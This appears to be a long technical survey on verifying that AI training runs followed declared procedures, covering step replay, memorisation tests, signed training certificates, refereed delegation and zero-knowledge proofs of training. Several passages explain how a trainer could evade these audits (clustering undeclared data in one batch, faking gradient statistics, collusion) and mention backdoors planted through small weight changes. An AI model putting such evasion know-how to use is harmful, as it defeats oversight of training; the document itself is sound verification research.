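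Claims about data are harder to check. Suppose a trainer uses 250 undeclared documents. If each is in a different step, replaying a random 1% of the steps misses them all 8% of the time. But 250 documents of ordinary length would easily fit into one batch of 16 million tokens, and if the trainer puts them all in one batch, the chance of missing them is 99%. Random replay can give good evidence that a trainer didn't use a large amount of undeclared data throughout a run, but it can't show that the trainer never used a particular document.

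The effect of false steps matters more than their number when checking the claim that the weights came from a stated procedure. Chip errors may falsify hundreds of steps in a large run without anyone noticing a difference in the model. But Choi and colleagues warn that small deliberate changes to the weights could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger. Changes near the end of a run probably deserve extra attention because little training follows that might undo them. Replaying all of the last 1,000 steps would increase the audit's compute by less than 0.1% of what the run used.

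### Single steps or whole intervals

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor can start from any step, but a trainer can't practically store every state. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a random step is on average about 500 steps after the nearest earlier checkpoint. An auditor who draws 1% of the steps gets about ten in each interval, and reaching the last of them requires re-running about 91% of the interval on average. A 1% check would therefore take nearly as much computation as the original run.

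The auditor can instead sample whole intervals, as in *OVIG*, where a committee re-runs the updates between one committed state and the next. Replaying 11 or 12 of the 1,150 intervals takes about 1% of the run's compute, but m is now the number of intervals that contain false steps. If 459 false steps are in 459 different intervals, the auditor still misses them all only 1% of the time. If they are consecutive, they fall in one or two intervals, and the auditor misses them all about 99% or 98% of the time. Shorter intervals reduce this problem but need more storage.

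Re-running even 1% of a large training run takes a lot of computation. Meta's 16,384 chips would need about 16 hours, and an auditor with 128 chips, enough for one copy of the model, would need almost three months. The auditor would also have to add numbers in the same order as the larger cluster did.

Another option is to decide right after each step whether to replay it, while the earlier state is still in memory. The auditor then gets the full benefit of sampling single steps without storing or regenerating any states. But the replay must run on the trainer's cluster during the training run, so the auditor needs some reason to trust the result.

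### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues used re-running training steps to settle who owns a model. Someone who steals a finished model has its final weights but not the earlier ones, so the real owner can prove their claim by showing how the weights developed. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the training settings, a list of the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, re-runs the Q largest moves in each epoch, and accepts each one if the recomputed weights are within a tolerance δ of the recorded ones. Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because honest updates tend to be small, so a forger's shortcuts should be easiest to see in the large ones.

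The tolerance δ was necessary because their hardware didn't give the same result twice. They repeated the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with the same starting weights and batches, and measured the error on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, but repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps gave 0.955. The deterministic settings available at the time reduced this only to 0.569.

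An auditor who checks Q stretches of k steps in each epoch of S steps re-runs a share Qk/S of the training. For ResNet-20, S was 390, so checking one stretch of 39 steps per epoch would mean replaying 10% of the run. This could also reveal nearly all the data. If the examples are reshuffled every epoch, the chance that a given example never appears in a checked stretch over 200 epochs is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Replaying 10% of a language model's training would reveal only about 10% of the data if the training used each example only once.

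The auditor also has to check the starting weights. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that it began from a lucky random start. Jia and colleagues tested statistically whether each layer's weights looked random. On average, the test could detect training after 7 steps for ResNet-20 and after 1 step for a larger model, ResNet-50. If the trainer started from an earlier model, it has to supply a proof for that model too.

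Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as honest training. Other researchers have since produced false records that pass such checks, and Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025) that nobody had yet fixed the weakness. An auditor should therefore require a commitment before the run, compare exact hashes wherever the hardware allows it, and pick most of the steps it re-runs at random so that the trainer cannot predict them.

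Chang and colleagues propose a different check that doesn't require the training data. The auditor constructs artificial data that would move the weights along the recorded path, trains new models on it and measures their accuracy on real test data. A genuine path should yield more realistic data, and therefore more accurate models, than a forged one. The check worked in their experiments, but it relies on the auditor comparing rival claimants' records and accepting the one that gives the highest accuracy. A regulator usually has only one record, so it would need to set a minimum accuracy instead, and it isn't obvious how to do that for a new kind of model.

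### Looking where something seems wrong

Xia and colleagues combine random draws with targeted ones. The trainer records the loss and the size of the update at every step, and the auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these values are. The auditor then draws some steps from the most unusual group and some from the rest. The ranking affects only which steps the auditor replays, and a step fails only if the replay doesn't match the record.

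They tested this on LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In 200-step runs on a model with 7 billion weights, the unusual group included 9 of the 15 steps with a changed learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 with a skipped update. On a smaller model, they compared audits that had at least a 90% chance of selecting a false step. Targeting cut the audit time by 49% and 67% for two patterns of learning-rate changes but increased it by 38% for skipped updates.

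A real auditor would find it hard to get these savings. Xia and colleagues decided how many steps to draw using their knowledge of which steps were false, which an auditor wouldn't have. The trainer also writes the values that determine the ranking, so it could report ordinary-looking numbers for a false step. It seems safer to make enough random draws to reach the desired chance of detection and treat any targeted draws as extra.

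### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

Choi and colleagues wanted a test cheap enough to apply to every part of a run. They found that a language model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect then fades. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on held-back documents − loss on d

The held-back documents come from the same dataset, but the trainer doesn't train on them. Suppose their average loss is 3.00 before a stretch of training and the loss on d is 2.98, so M is 0.02. Afterwards the two losses are 2.99 and 2.90, so M is 0.09. The rise of 0.07 suggests that the trainer used d in that stretch. Averaging over many documents gives a clear pattern, since one document is only weak evidence.

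The auditor can also put an upper limit on how much declared data the trainer left out. They calculate the rise in M for each held-back document and find the level that a tenth of them fall below. A document that the trainer skipped should behave like a held-back one, so about a tenth of the skipped documents should fall below this level too. If 5% of all the declared documents do, the trainer skipped at most half of them (0.05 / 0.10). This limit doesn't show that the trainer skipped anything, so the auditor would replay a suspicious stretch to find out.

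In the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. Using only 1% of the documents, the test distinguished honest stretches of training from ones where they had left out data. They estimate that their tests take 1.3% of the original training compute at that rate. The memory effect was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion weights, but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

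The test doesn't detect added data, because the auditor can't measure the model's memory of documents they don't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text to one stretch, or 5% more data in the form of GitHub code, the memory scores looked normal. But the weights had moved unusually far, and replaying the stretch exposed the addition. The researchers concede that a modest amount of data added in a few stretches would escape both checks.

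They also suggest a way to stop a trainer from inventing a different dataset to fit its finished checkpoints. The random seed that sets the starting weights and data order is a hash of the dataset itself:

seed = H( H(d₁) ∥ H(d₂) ∥ ... ∥ H(dₐ) ∥ r )

where d₁ to dₐ are the documents and r is a random number that lets the trainer try several seeds. Changing one letter in one document would change the order of all the data, which would then no longer match what the checkpoints remember. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

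An auditor can find traces of the data order even without intermediate checkpoints. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model predicts each training document and compared this with the document's position in the run. Models tend to predict later documents better, so the quality of a model's predictions should correlate with the order of its own training data. They tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million times.

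Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test to show that someone has built on another developer's model, but an auditor could also use it to link released weights to a random data order that the trainer committed to before the run. A positive result doesn't rule out undeclared data because, as Liu and Sharma point out, a model can show the expected traces of its declared data and still have learned from other data.

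Statistics about the training process have a similar weakness. Nguyen and colleagues compared gradient statistics from honest runs with those from fabricated runs that copied genuine values, using models with up to 500,000 weights. None of their statistical detectors could distinguish the two, and only replay exposed the fabrication. Statistical tests are useful for deciding which steps to replay, but a normal result is weak evidence of honesty.

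### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system records each training step and replays about 1% of them during the run, on the trainer's own machines. The auditor receives a certificate containing the signed records and replay results. They check that the signatures are valid, that each step begins where the last one ended, and that the system replayed the steps it should have. These checks take far less work than repeating any of the training.

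Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, so the software first makes a smaller fingerprint. It multiplies each weight matrix W by a fixed matrix Q that has far fewer columns than W, then hashes the results. For example, if one row of W is (1, 2, 3) and Q has a single column of ones, the product is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A trainer who altered that row would have to change at least two weights to keep the total at 6. The real Q has random columns, and with l of them, a change that leaves the fingerprint the same has to alter at least l + 1 weights in a row. The auditor can also calculate the fingerprint of a released model and look for it in the certificate, which helps link the model to the run.

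The software signs each record with a key that it uses only once, then hashes that key to make the next one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash, so someone who obtained the current key still couldn't re-sign earlier records. After recording the states before and after a step, the software combines the records with a secret value to produce a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, it replays the step. The trainer can't predict whether a step will be replayed while running it. The trainer also can't keep restarting until the random numbers are favorable, because the auditor registers every attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

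To replay a step, the software subtracts the latest update from the weights, retrieves a saved copy of the optimiser's earlier values and runs the step's program again. It then compares all the optimiser's values, one randomly chosen weight and the fingerprint of the weights. Undeclared data would normally change the optimiser's running averages, so replaying that step should expose it. In tests with 1% of steps replayed, the system almost always caught added, removed and substituted text when the amounts were large enough to matter for poisoning (planting harmful behaviour through the training data). The detection rates closely matched those predicted by theory, and the system also caught additions that the memory tests of Choi and colleagues missed.

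The mathematical guarantee is much weaker for a change that affects only the weights, because the software compares only the fingerprint and a single weight. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million weights while keeping its fingerprint the same, but the fingerprint still revealed every altered version they report. That is encouraging, but comparing a full hash of the weights at each replayed step would be safer, and it should add little to the overall time because the software replays so few steps.

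The certificate is only as trustworthy as the program that signs it, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to hide its keys. They assume the trainer can't imitate the program, extract its code or change it without invalidating the certificate. The program has not had a full professional security audit. As a small test, they gave the AI model Kimi K3 eight hours to produce a false certificate, and it failed. An AI company would have skilled engineers and months to try. The assumption may be reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models that Liu and Sharma run, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it for a company with billions of dollars at stake. The regulator would need special hardware to protect the program, or replays on machines the trainer doesn't control.

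### From 2 billion weights to the largest models

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. The overheads reached 19% in time and 11% in memory on the largest model, which they trained on two GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B has 200 times as many weights as that model, and Meta trained it on about 8,000 times as many chips. If the extra time stayed at 19%, a 67-day run would take nearly 13 days longer.

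Making every sum repeatable across thousands of chips is likely to be a bigger obstacle than memory. If 2,048 eight-chip machines split a copy of the full state equally, each machine stores only about 2.4 gigabytes. The tests also didn't cover the combinations of parallelism that the largest runs use.

Chip errors are probably the most serious problem. At the failure rates in the previous section, replaying 1% of the steps in a run like Llama 3.1 405B's would uncover about 3 to 26 errors. The checking procedure that Liu and Sharma describe rejects a certificate if any replay produces a mismatch, so even at the lower error rate, an honest run would pass only about 7% of the time. If the auditor allowed 26 mismatches, a trainer with reliable chips could falsify 1,000 steps and usually pass, because the replays would uncover only about 10 of them. Large runs would therefore need a way to identify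 chip errors as they happen. The rule against abandoned runs would also need an exception for crashes.

Some evidence suggests that replay can work on larger models. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps of LoRA training bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. But LoRA trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, so the auditor has much less state to restore and compare than in pre-training. A good next test would be to pre-train a model with tens of billions of weights on several hundred chips, deliberately introduce both chip errors and false steps, and measure how often an auditor can distinguish them.

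## Tracing a disagreement to one operation

If an auditor re-runs a step and gets a different result, the trainer can claim that the auditor made the mistake. A court deciding between them probably has no cluster to run the step a third time. Refereed delegation lets a referee with very little computing power find out who is wrong. Two parties run the same program, and if their results differ, the referee traces the difference to a single operation and recomputes only that. The procedure works if at least one party is honest.

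Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, describe a version for a customer who hires several servers. If two servers start in the same state but finish in different ones, some step must have taken them from the same state to different states. Each step has only one correct result, so at least one server got that step wrong. To find the step, the referee can ask both servers for a hash of their state at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the referee searches the second half in the same way, and otherwise the first half. For a program of 1.15 million steps, this takes at most 21 rounds.

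*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) presents a prototype for Windows programs, and blockchains such as Arbitrum and Optimism later adopted the idea, with the blockchain as referee. In these systems, a step is a single processor instruction, and every write to memory also requires an update to a Merkle tree. Allen and colleagues consider this unsuitable for machine learning. One training step of Llama 3.1 405B involves about 3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, so the overhead would be enormous. Verde, by Arun and colleagues, instead searches for the disagreement first among whole training steps and then among the tensor operations within one step.

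### Finding the first differing step

Suppose a customer hires two providers, A and B, to train the same model for a million steps. Both receive the same graph, starting weights, data and settings. Each saves a checkpoint every 10,000 steps and sends the referee the hashes of all 100.

1. The first 37 hashes match and the 38th differs, so the providers first disagreed somewhere between steps 370,000 and 380,000.
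2. Both providers re-run those 10,000 steps from the last matching checkpoint, save a checkpoint every 100 steps and send another 100 hashes. The referee finds the first difference and narrows the search to 100 steps.
3. Both re-run the 100 steps and send a hash for each one. The referee now has a single step with one agreed starting state and two different results.

The referee has received only 600 hashes, or about 19 kilobytes. Arun and colleagues don't use the halfway method here because sending such a short list all at once is quicker.

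With N checkpoints at each level, each provider re-runs a share of the training equal to

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + ... = 1/(N − 1)

This is 5.3% for N = 20 and 1.01% for N = 100, just under the 6% and 1.1% mentioned earlier. For Llama 3.1 405B, 20 full states would need about 97 terabytes of storage and 100 would need about 486. On Meta's cluster, the re-run would take about three and a half days with 20 checkpoints and 16 hours with 100. The extra disks are probably worth buying if disputes are likely, since a re-run with only 20 checkpoints would tie up 16,384 chips for almost three more days.

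### Finding the first differing operation

For a model of this size, re-running the disputed step would require the referee to have nearly 5 terabytes of state and many chips, so both providers re-run it instead. They each make an entry for every node of the graph, listing its operation, its connections to other nodes, and the hashes of its input and output tensors. Each provider then hashes each of its entries and sends the list of hashes to the referee.

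In the earlier one-weight example, suppose both providers calculate an error of 1, but A reports a gradient of 3 for the weight and B reports 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's new weight is 1.7 and B's is 1.8. The table shows the entries with invented two-character hashes.

| Node | A's calculation | A's hash | B's calculation | B's hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 4c | 2 | 4c |
| Example | 3 and 5 | 91 | 3 and 5 | 91 |
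| Prediction | 2 × 3 = 6 | e7 | 2 × 3 = 6 | e7 |
| Error | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0b | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0b |
| Loss | ½ × 1² = 0.5 | d2 | ½ × 1² = 0.5 | d2 |
| Gradient for the prediction | 1 | 58 | 1 | 58 |
| Gradient for the weight | 1 × 3 = 3 | a3 | 1 × 3 = 2 | f6 |
| New weight | 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7 | 3e | 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8 | c9 |

At first, the referee sees only the two columns of hashes. They differ from the seventh row on, so the referee asks both providers for their full seventh entries. These list the same operation and the same input hashes but different output hashes. The referee obtains the inputs, 1 and 3, checks them against the agreed hashes and multiplies them. The product is 3, so B is wrong. B's last row also differs from A's, but B calculated it correctly from the wrong gradient, so the referee has to look for the first difference.

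Some disputes require no arithmetic. If B had claimed that the inputs were 1 and 2, its multiplication would be correct, since 1 × 2 = 2. The referee would still reject the claim, because the second input comes from the example node, and both providers have already agreed that this node's output includes 3. If the disputed input is a tensor from the starting checkpoint, the referee asks each provider for a Merkle proof that the checkpoint contains it, and only the honest provider can supply one. If the providers list different operations or connections, the referee looks up the correct ones in the graph.

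In a large model, even one operation can be too much for a referee with little computing power. Multiplying a batch of 16 million tokens by one of Llama 3.1 405B's larger matrices takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. One of Meta's chips could do this in about 70 seconds, but an ordinary computer would need far longer. Arun and colleagues suggest splitting such an operation into smaller ones and continuing the search. The referee could eventually check a single number in the output, which takes as few as 16,384 multiplications. The tensor hashes would then have to be Merkle roots themselves, so that a provider could prove that a few rows or columns belong to the agreed tensors.

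### Why the step's hash has to contain the operation hashes

The search through the operations works only if each provider's list is tied to the result it has already claimed. If the hash of a step covered only the new state, B could claim a new weight of 1.8 and then send a list identical to A's, and the referee would find no operation on which they differed. In the one-weight model, the referee could notice that the last output was not 1.8. But a real state contains thousands of tensors, and the referee would have to download it to compare one hash of the whole state with thousands of separate tensor hashes.

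Arun and colleagues therefore make the hash of each checkpoint the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the operation hashes of the step that produced it. In the example, the tree has eight leaves. When B sends its list, the referee builds the tree and compares its root with the one B sent during the search for the step. If B has changed any entry, the roots won't match and B loses. The same tree provides the Merkle proofs for tensors in the starting checkpoint.

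With two providers, lying about earlier checkpoints doesn't help either, because the search always ends at a step whose starting state the honest provider accepted. But *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a tournament among many parties that fails because they can lie during the search. To prevent this, each party commits at the start to a Merkle tree with a leaf for every step, then proves that each answer comes from that tree. An honest party then needs to play only about log₂ p matches against p opponents. Gensyn, the company behind Verde, describes a similar second tree that combines the hashes of all the training steps. However, building it requires hashing every step, which Arun and colleagues introduced widely spaced checkpoints to avoid.

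### A second run of a frontier model

The biggest obstacle for a large training run is that someone has to do it twice. A second run of Llama 3.1 405B would take another 26 million chip-hours. Reproducible arithmetic would add more. Even at the smallest overhead measured in training with RepOps (67%), two runs would take about 3.3 times as many chip-hours as one ordinary run. A full second run would reveal even a single false step, because that step would change the final hash.

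Few organisations have enough chips for the second run, and many of those are the trainer's competitors or suppliers. Whoever does it needs the data, the starting weights and the full specification, and Verde's referee also has access to all three. A regulator with its own cluster could do the second run, and a court could act as referee.

Both parties must get identical bits, and chip errors make this unlikely even if both are honest. At the error rates discussed earlier, two clusters of 16,384 chips would together produce an unreported error about every 20 minutes to 3 hours. After the first error, every later hash would differ, and the party with the faulty chip would have to repeat every step since the error. Comparing results only at the end would therefore be impractical, so the parties would have to compare hashes throughout the run and restart from an agreed state after each error.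 Verde also treats the party with the wrong result as dishonest, so large runs would need a separate procedure for chip errors.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, adapt the search so that honest parties don't need to get bit-for-bit identical results. They first measure how much each operation's output varies between types of GPU, and set limits from those measurements. A challenger then looks for the first part of the graph where the results differ by more than these limits, and repeats the search within that part until one operation remains. A committee recomputes that operation and votes on whether the result is acceptable. The challenger can instead use a limit calculated from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, which doesn't require a vote. In tests on four models, the measured limits were typically 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones for language models. Deliberate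 changes that stayed within the calculated limits altered the output of Qwen3-8B in up to 2.4% of attempts, but none of those within the measured limits succeeded.

However, Yao and colleagues tested finished models, using 32-bit arithmetic. In training, each accepted difference would carry over into the next step, so two honest runs could move far apart without any operation exceeding its limit. The method is therefore better suited to checking one step from an agreed state than to comparing two long runs.

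The parties also need to follow the same graph, so the trainer has to give the second party its amendments and its log of choices. The search can't show whether the log is genuine. If the trainer invented a web page and put it in the log, the second party would train on the same page and get the same result.

Refereed delegation also fails if the parties collude, because two parties who report the same false result leave no dispute to settle. If their false results differ, the referee exposes one party and accepts the other's result. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) argues that there may be no honest party if all of them care only about profit. For example, a challenger who earns money only by finding errors has little reason to keep checking a provider that never makes any. Yao and colleagues propose paying for random audits out of users' fees so that some checking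 continues. Arun and colleagues add that two providers may share a fault without colluding, for example because they rent the same data centre.

### Re-running only a disputed segment

An auditor can avoid the second full run by re-running one interval from the trainer's recorded state and using the referee only if the results differ. In a version of Verde that Gensyn describes, the trainer commits to its checkpoints and a verifier re-runs one randomly chosen interval. For Llama 3.1 405B, an interval of 1,000 steps is about 0.09% of the run. Re-running it would take the original cluster 83 minutes and an auditor with 128 chips about a week. If the auditor saved 32 checkpoints during the re-run, it could find the first differing step by repeating only about 3% of the interval.

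This seems the best use of Verde for a frontier run. Chip errors in one interval don't affect the auditor's check of another, because each check starts from a recorded state. If the auditor finds a false step, the evidence is a single operation that a court can recompute, so the trainer can't dismiss the mismatch as a fault in the auditor's cluster. The trainer could still blame one of its own chips, and the auditor would need the evidence described earlier to judge that claim.

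The disadvantage is that the auditor again misses most isolated false steps. Gensyn relies on a penalty much larger than the payment for the job. Yao and colleagues calculate how large it has to be. If false accusations are rare enough to ignore, the penalty must exceed

money saved by cheating / chance of detection

If a provider could save $1 million by skipping work and had a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to deter it. This approach makes sense for hired providers, who can put down a deposit. It is harder to apply to a company hiding a breach of the law, because nobody knows how much the secret is worth to the company.

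*OVIG* also uses deposits and penalties, but a committee re-runs each interval and votes on the result. This process added 14.3% to the total computation when fine-tuning a Qwen3 model. A majority of the committee has to be honest, so three colluding members out of five could approve a false interval. In refereed delegation, one honest party would be enough to expose it. However, *OVIG* accepts small differences between types of GPU, which Verde does not.

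### What Gensyn has deployed

Gensyn says its evaluation checker, Judge, already uses both Verde and RepOps. *Introducing Judge* describes the first application, a game in which models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as they receive more evidence. Judge then decides which answer is right. If providers running the evaluation disagree, Verde can trace the difference to one operation. Neither of the company's two accounts of Judge gives the number of providers or the number of disputes settled.

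A newer Gensyn product, the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), runs finished models and produces a receipt that links each answer to the model, prompt and settings. Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain in *Introducing REE* that another party verifies the answer by repeating the whole computation on its own hardware. That is practical for a single answer, which takes far less computation than a training run. According to Gensyn's documentation, REE supports models with up to 72 billion weights, but some receipts from older versions may not match when users re-run them with the current one, and parts of the software are proprietary. An auditor would therefore have to keep the right version and trust some code that outsiders can't inspect.

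In April 2026, Gensyn launched Delphi, a platform for betting on future events where AI models settle the bets. Gensyn (2026) claimed "millions in test volume" for Delphi before the launch. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* states that the models run in REE and that deposits and penalties for dishonest operators will be phased in.

Gensyn lists no current developer tools for checking training. The company has archived RL Swarm, its system for reinforcement learning across many computers, and says no official swarms are running. Arun and colleagues' published benchmarks for Verde cover models with up to 8 billion weights, each on a single GPU. They measure the overhead of reproducible arithmetic, but not of a complete dispute.

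## Proving a step without revealing it

Replaying a step, or settling a dispute over it, usually requires showing someone the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. The trainer runs the step and computes a short file that lets the auditor verify that the step was correct without learning anything else about it.

The auditor starts with four hashes from the training record: for the specification, the state before the step, the batch and the state after it. The trainer proves that it knows an f, an Sᵢ and a Bᵢ that match the first three hashes, and that

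H( f(Sᵢ, Bᵢ) ) = the recorded hash of Sᵢ₊₁

A proof of a training step can also show that every document in the batch belongs to the committed dataset. Allen and colleagues caution that people often call a proof zero-knowledge when it is only succinct, meaning short and quick to check. A succinct proof can still leak information about the weights, so a trainer with secrets to protect needs a proof that is both succinct and zero-knowledge.

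### Why rounding gets in the way

Proof systems save work by checking random combinations of numbers instead of checking every number. Suppose the trainer claims that AB = C, where (with a slash between rows)

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), C = (19 22 / 43 50)

The auditor picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. Here Br is (17, 23), and both sides equal (63, 143). If the trainer had claimed 51 instead of 50, the right-hand side would be (63, 145) and the test would fail. For matrices with n rows and columns, the test takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, which is over 5,000 times fewer at the width of Llama 3.1 405B.

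The test needs exact arithmetic. The two sides add their terms in different orders, so a chip's rounding would often make a correct product fail. Proof systems therefore avoid rounding by working in a finite field. Its elements are the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and results wrap around after p − 1. If p is 97, then 50 + 60 = 13.

To use a finite field, the trainer must convert its weights to whole numbers. One system multiplies them by 2¹⁶ and rounds, so 0.3 becomes 19,661. The proof then covers a whole-number version of the step, which gives slightly different weights from the step the chips ran. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for checking a finished model's answers but not for checking training, where the aim is to show what the hardware did. A trainer could avoid this difference by training in whole numbers, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues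 say no frontier model is yet pre-trained entirely that way.

Some operations also don't consist of additions and multiplications. A common example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The trainer can supply the binary digits of each number, and the proof can show that each digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, that the digits add up to the number, and that the sign digit gives the right output. For more complicated functions, the proof can show that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

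### What researchers have proved so far

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes an early proof of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and two systems for neural networks. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, proved training steps for a network with eight hidden layers. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the Kaizen system and tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, moved to language models with a system later renamed VeriLoRA.

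| System | What it proves | Batch | Time to prove a step | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (Sun and colleagues) | Full training, 10 million weights | 64 images | 6.2 seconds alone, 0.84 seconds in groups of 16 steps | 32-bit whole numbers in a finite field |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Full training, 10 million weights | 16 images | 15 minutes | Finite field |
| VeriLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | LoRA fine-tuning, 13 billion weights | One small batch | About 250 seconds | Finite field |

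The first version of the Kaizen paper (February 2024) reported 22 minutes per step, which probably explains why later accounts give different speeds for it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the 250-second figure for VeriLoRA on one A100 GPU. VeriLoRA's proof must cover the forward and backward passes through all 13 billion weights, but only the updates to LoRA's small added matrices.

Kaizen is much slower than zkDL partly because it also folds the proof of each step into a single proof of the whole run so far. That proof is 1.63 megabytes, and the auditor can check it in 0.13 seconds, however many steps it covers. With zkDL, checking takes about 0.19 seconds per step even when the trainer proves 1,024 steps together, so checking a million steps would take the auditor about two days. But Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove each step, so proving a million steps would take over 28 years of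 computing time, even for a model with only 10 million weights.

zkDL's figures give a rough idea of the distance to a frontier run. A step with 10 million weights and 64 images takes about 6 × 10 million × 64, or 3.8 billion, operations. At 0.84 seconds per step, zkDL proves about 4.6 billion operations per second. Each of Meta's chips performed 400 trillion per second when training Llama 3, nearly 90,000 times as many. Larger batches would probably narrow the gap, since zkDL took almost as long to prove a step with 16 images as one with 64. Even so, proving all of a $100 million run would cost far more than the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2025, with an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times.

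In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) instead prove that the finished model is close to the optimum. Such a proof could show that a simple model fits its data, but not how much computation the trainer used or in what order the data came.

### Checking the numbers the chips produced

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design in which the trainer keeps its normal 16-bit arithmetic and proves only small, randomly chosen parts of the run. Nobody has built it yet. It would work as follows:

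1. The trainer commits to its specification, dataset and starting weights. The auditor then picks random documents, and the trainer runs one step on them and proves it. The trainer couldn't have prepared this step in advance, so the proof ties the commitment to a real computation.
2. During the run, the trainer hashes six tensors in each layer at every step: the layer's input and output and four tensors from attention. Devices on the links between machines hash the traffic.
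3. Once the hashes are fixed, the auditor chooses a step, a tensor and some random entries in it.
4. The trainer re-runs the relevant operations on its own chips and gives the results to a checking program.
5. The program tests these values against the hashes and against each other. The trainer sends the auditor a proof that the program ran correctly and found no errors.

The checking program is public and runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly without revealing its inputs. The specification is one of these private inputs, and the program first confirms that it matches the committed hash. The auditor can work out the number of layers and the rough size of the model, but doesn't see the rest of the design.

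The program checks only part of the step's arithmetic. In the earlier one-weight example, the gradient for the weight was 1 × 3 = 3. The trainer would supply all three numbers, and the program would confirm that they belong to the hashed tensors and that the multiplication is right. In a large matrix product, the program does this for only a few thousand entries of the output.

Rounding is no longer an obstacle, because the program can describe it in whole numbers. Suppose a chip keeps two significant digits, so that 1.3 × 1.7 = 2.21 becomes 2.2. In whole numbers,

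13 × 17 = 22 × 10 + 1

The trainer supplies the 22 and the remainder of 1. The program checks the equation and checks that the remainder is small enough for 22 to be the nearest value. The proof uses only exact arithmetic, but it concerns the rounded number the chip produced. The program also has to add in the same order as the chip.

The hashes from the network make it harder for the trainer to fabricate a step. If a sampled tensor crossed the network, the trainer has to prove that the chosen value appears under both its own hash and the device's. The device would use SHA-256, which is fast enough for network hardware but takes about 7,500 constraints per block of data in a proof (a constraint is one of the basic equations that a proof system checks). The trainer would use Poseidon, which takes only about 75 constraints but is too slow for network hardware.

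### How much the samples can miss

Random entries can miss errors just as random steps can. The proposed design uses 4,605 entries, and if 1% of a tensor's entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹

or about 10⁻²⁰. To reach the same probability when only 0.1% of the entries are wrong, the auditor needs 46,052. Isolated errors still escape easily. In Llama 3.1 405B, one of the matrix products in attention has 33.6 million output entries for a text of 2,048 tokens, and a single wrong entry would escape 4,605 checks more than 99.98% of the time.

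The probability of 10⁻²⁰ also applies only to a tensor that the auditor has already chosen. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest checking 10,000 single operations, 500 layers in one direction (forward or backward), 100 chains of six layers and 10 complete steps. If 1% of the steps were wrong in every operation, these checks would almost certainly find one. If each of those steps instead contained only one false matrix product out of about 2,600, and the auditor chose everything at random, the checks would find a false product only about 17% of the time. Like random replay, these checks are much better at catching widespread cheating than a small, deliberate change.

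### Enforcing a compute limit

The auditor can't count the operations in a secret specification, so the checking program keeps the running total described earlier, and each proof makes it public:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + compute for step t, with F(t) ≤ the declared maximum

A training step of Llama 3.1 405B on 16 million tokens takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. A trainer that had declared a maximum of 10²⁵ operations could run about 257,000 such steps but could not produce a valid proof for the next one. Adding each step's operations to the running total and comparing that total with the maximum takes fewer than 100 constraints.

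The trainer proves only some of the steps, so in principle it could misstate the total compute used between them. This hardly matters if one specification covers the whole run, because the total is then the number of steps times the compute per step. If the trainer amends the specification, the auditor should ask for proofs of at least one step from before the change and one from after it.

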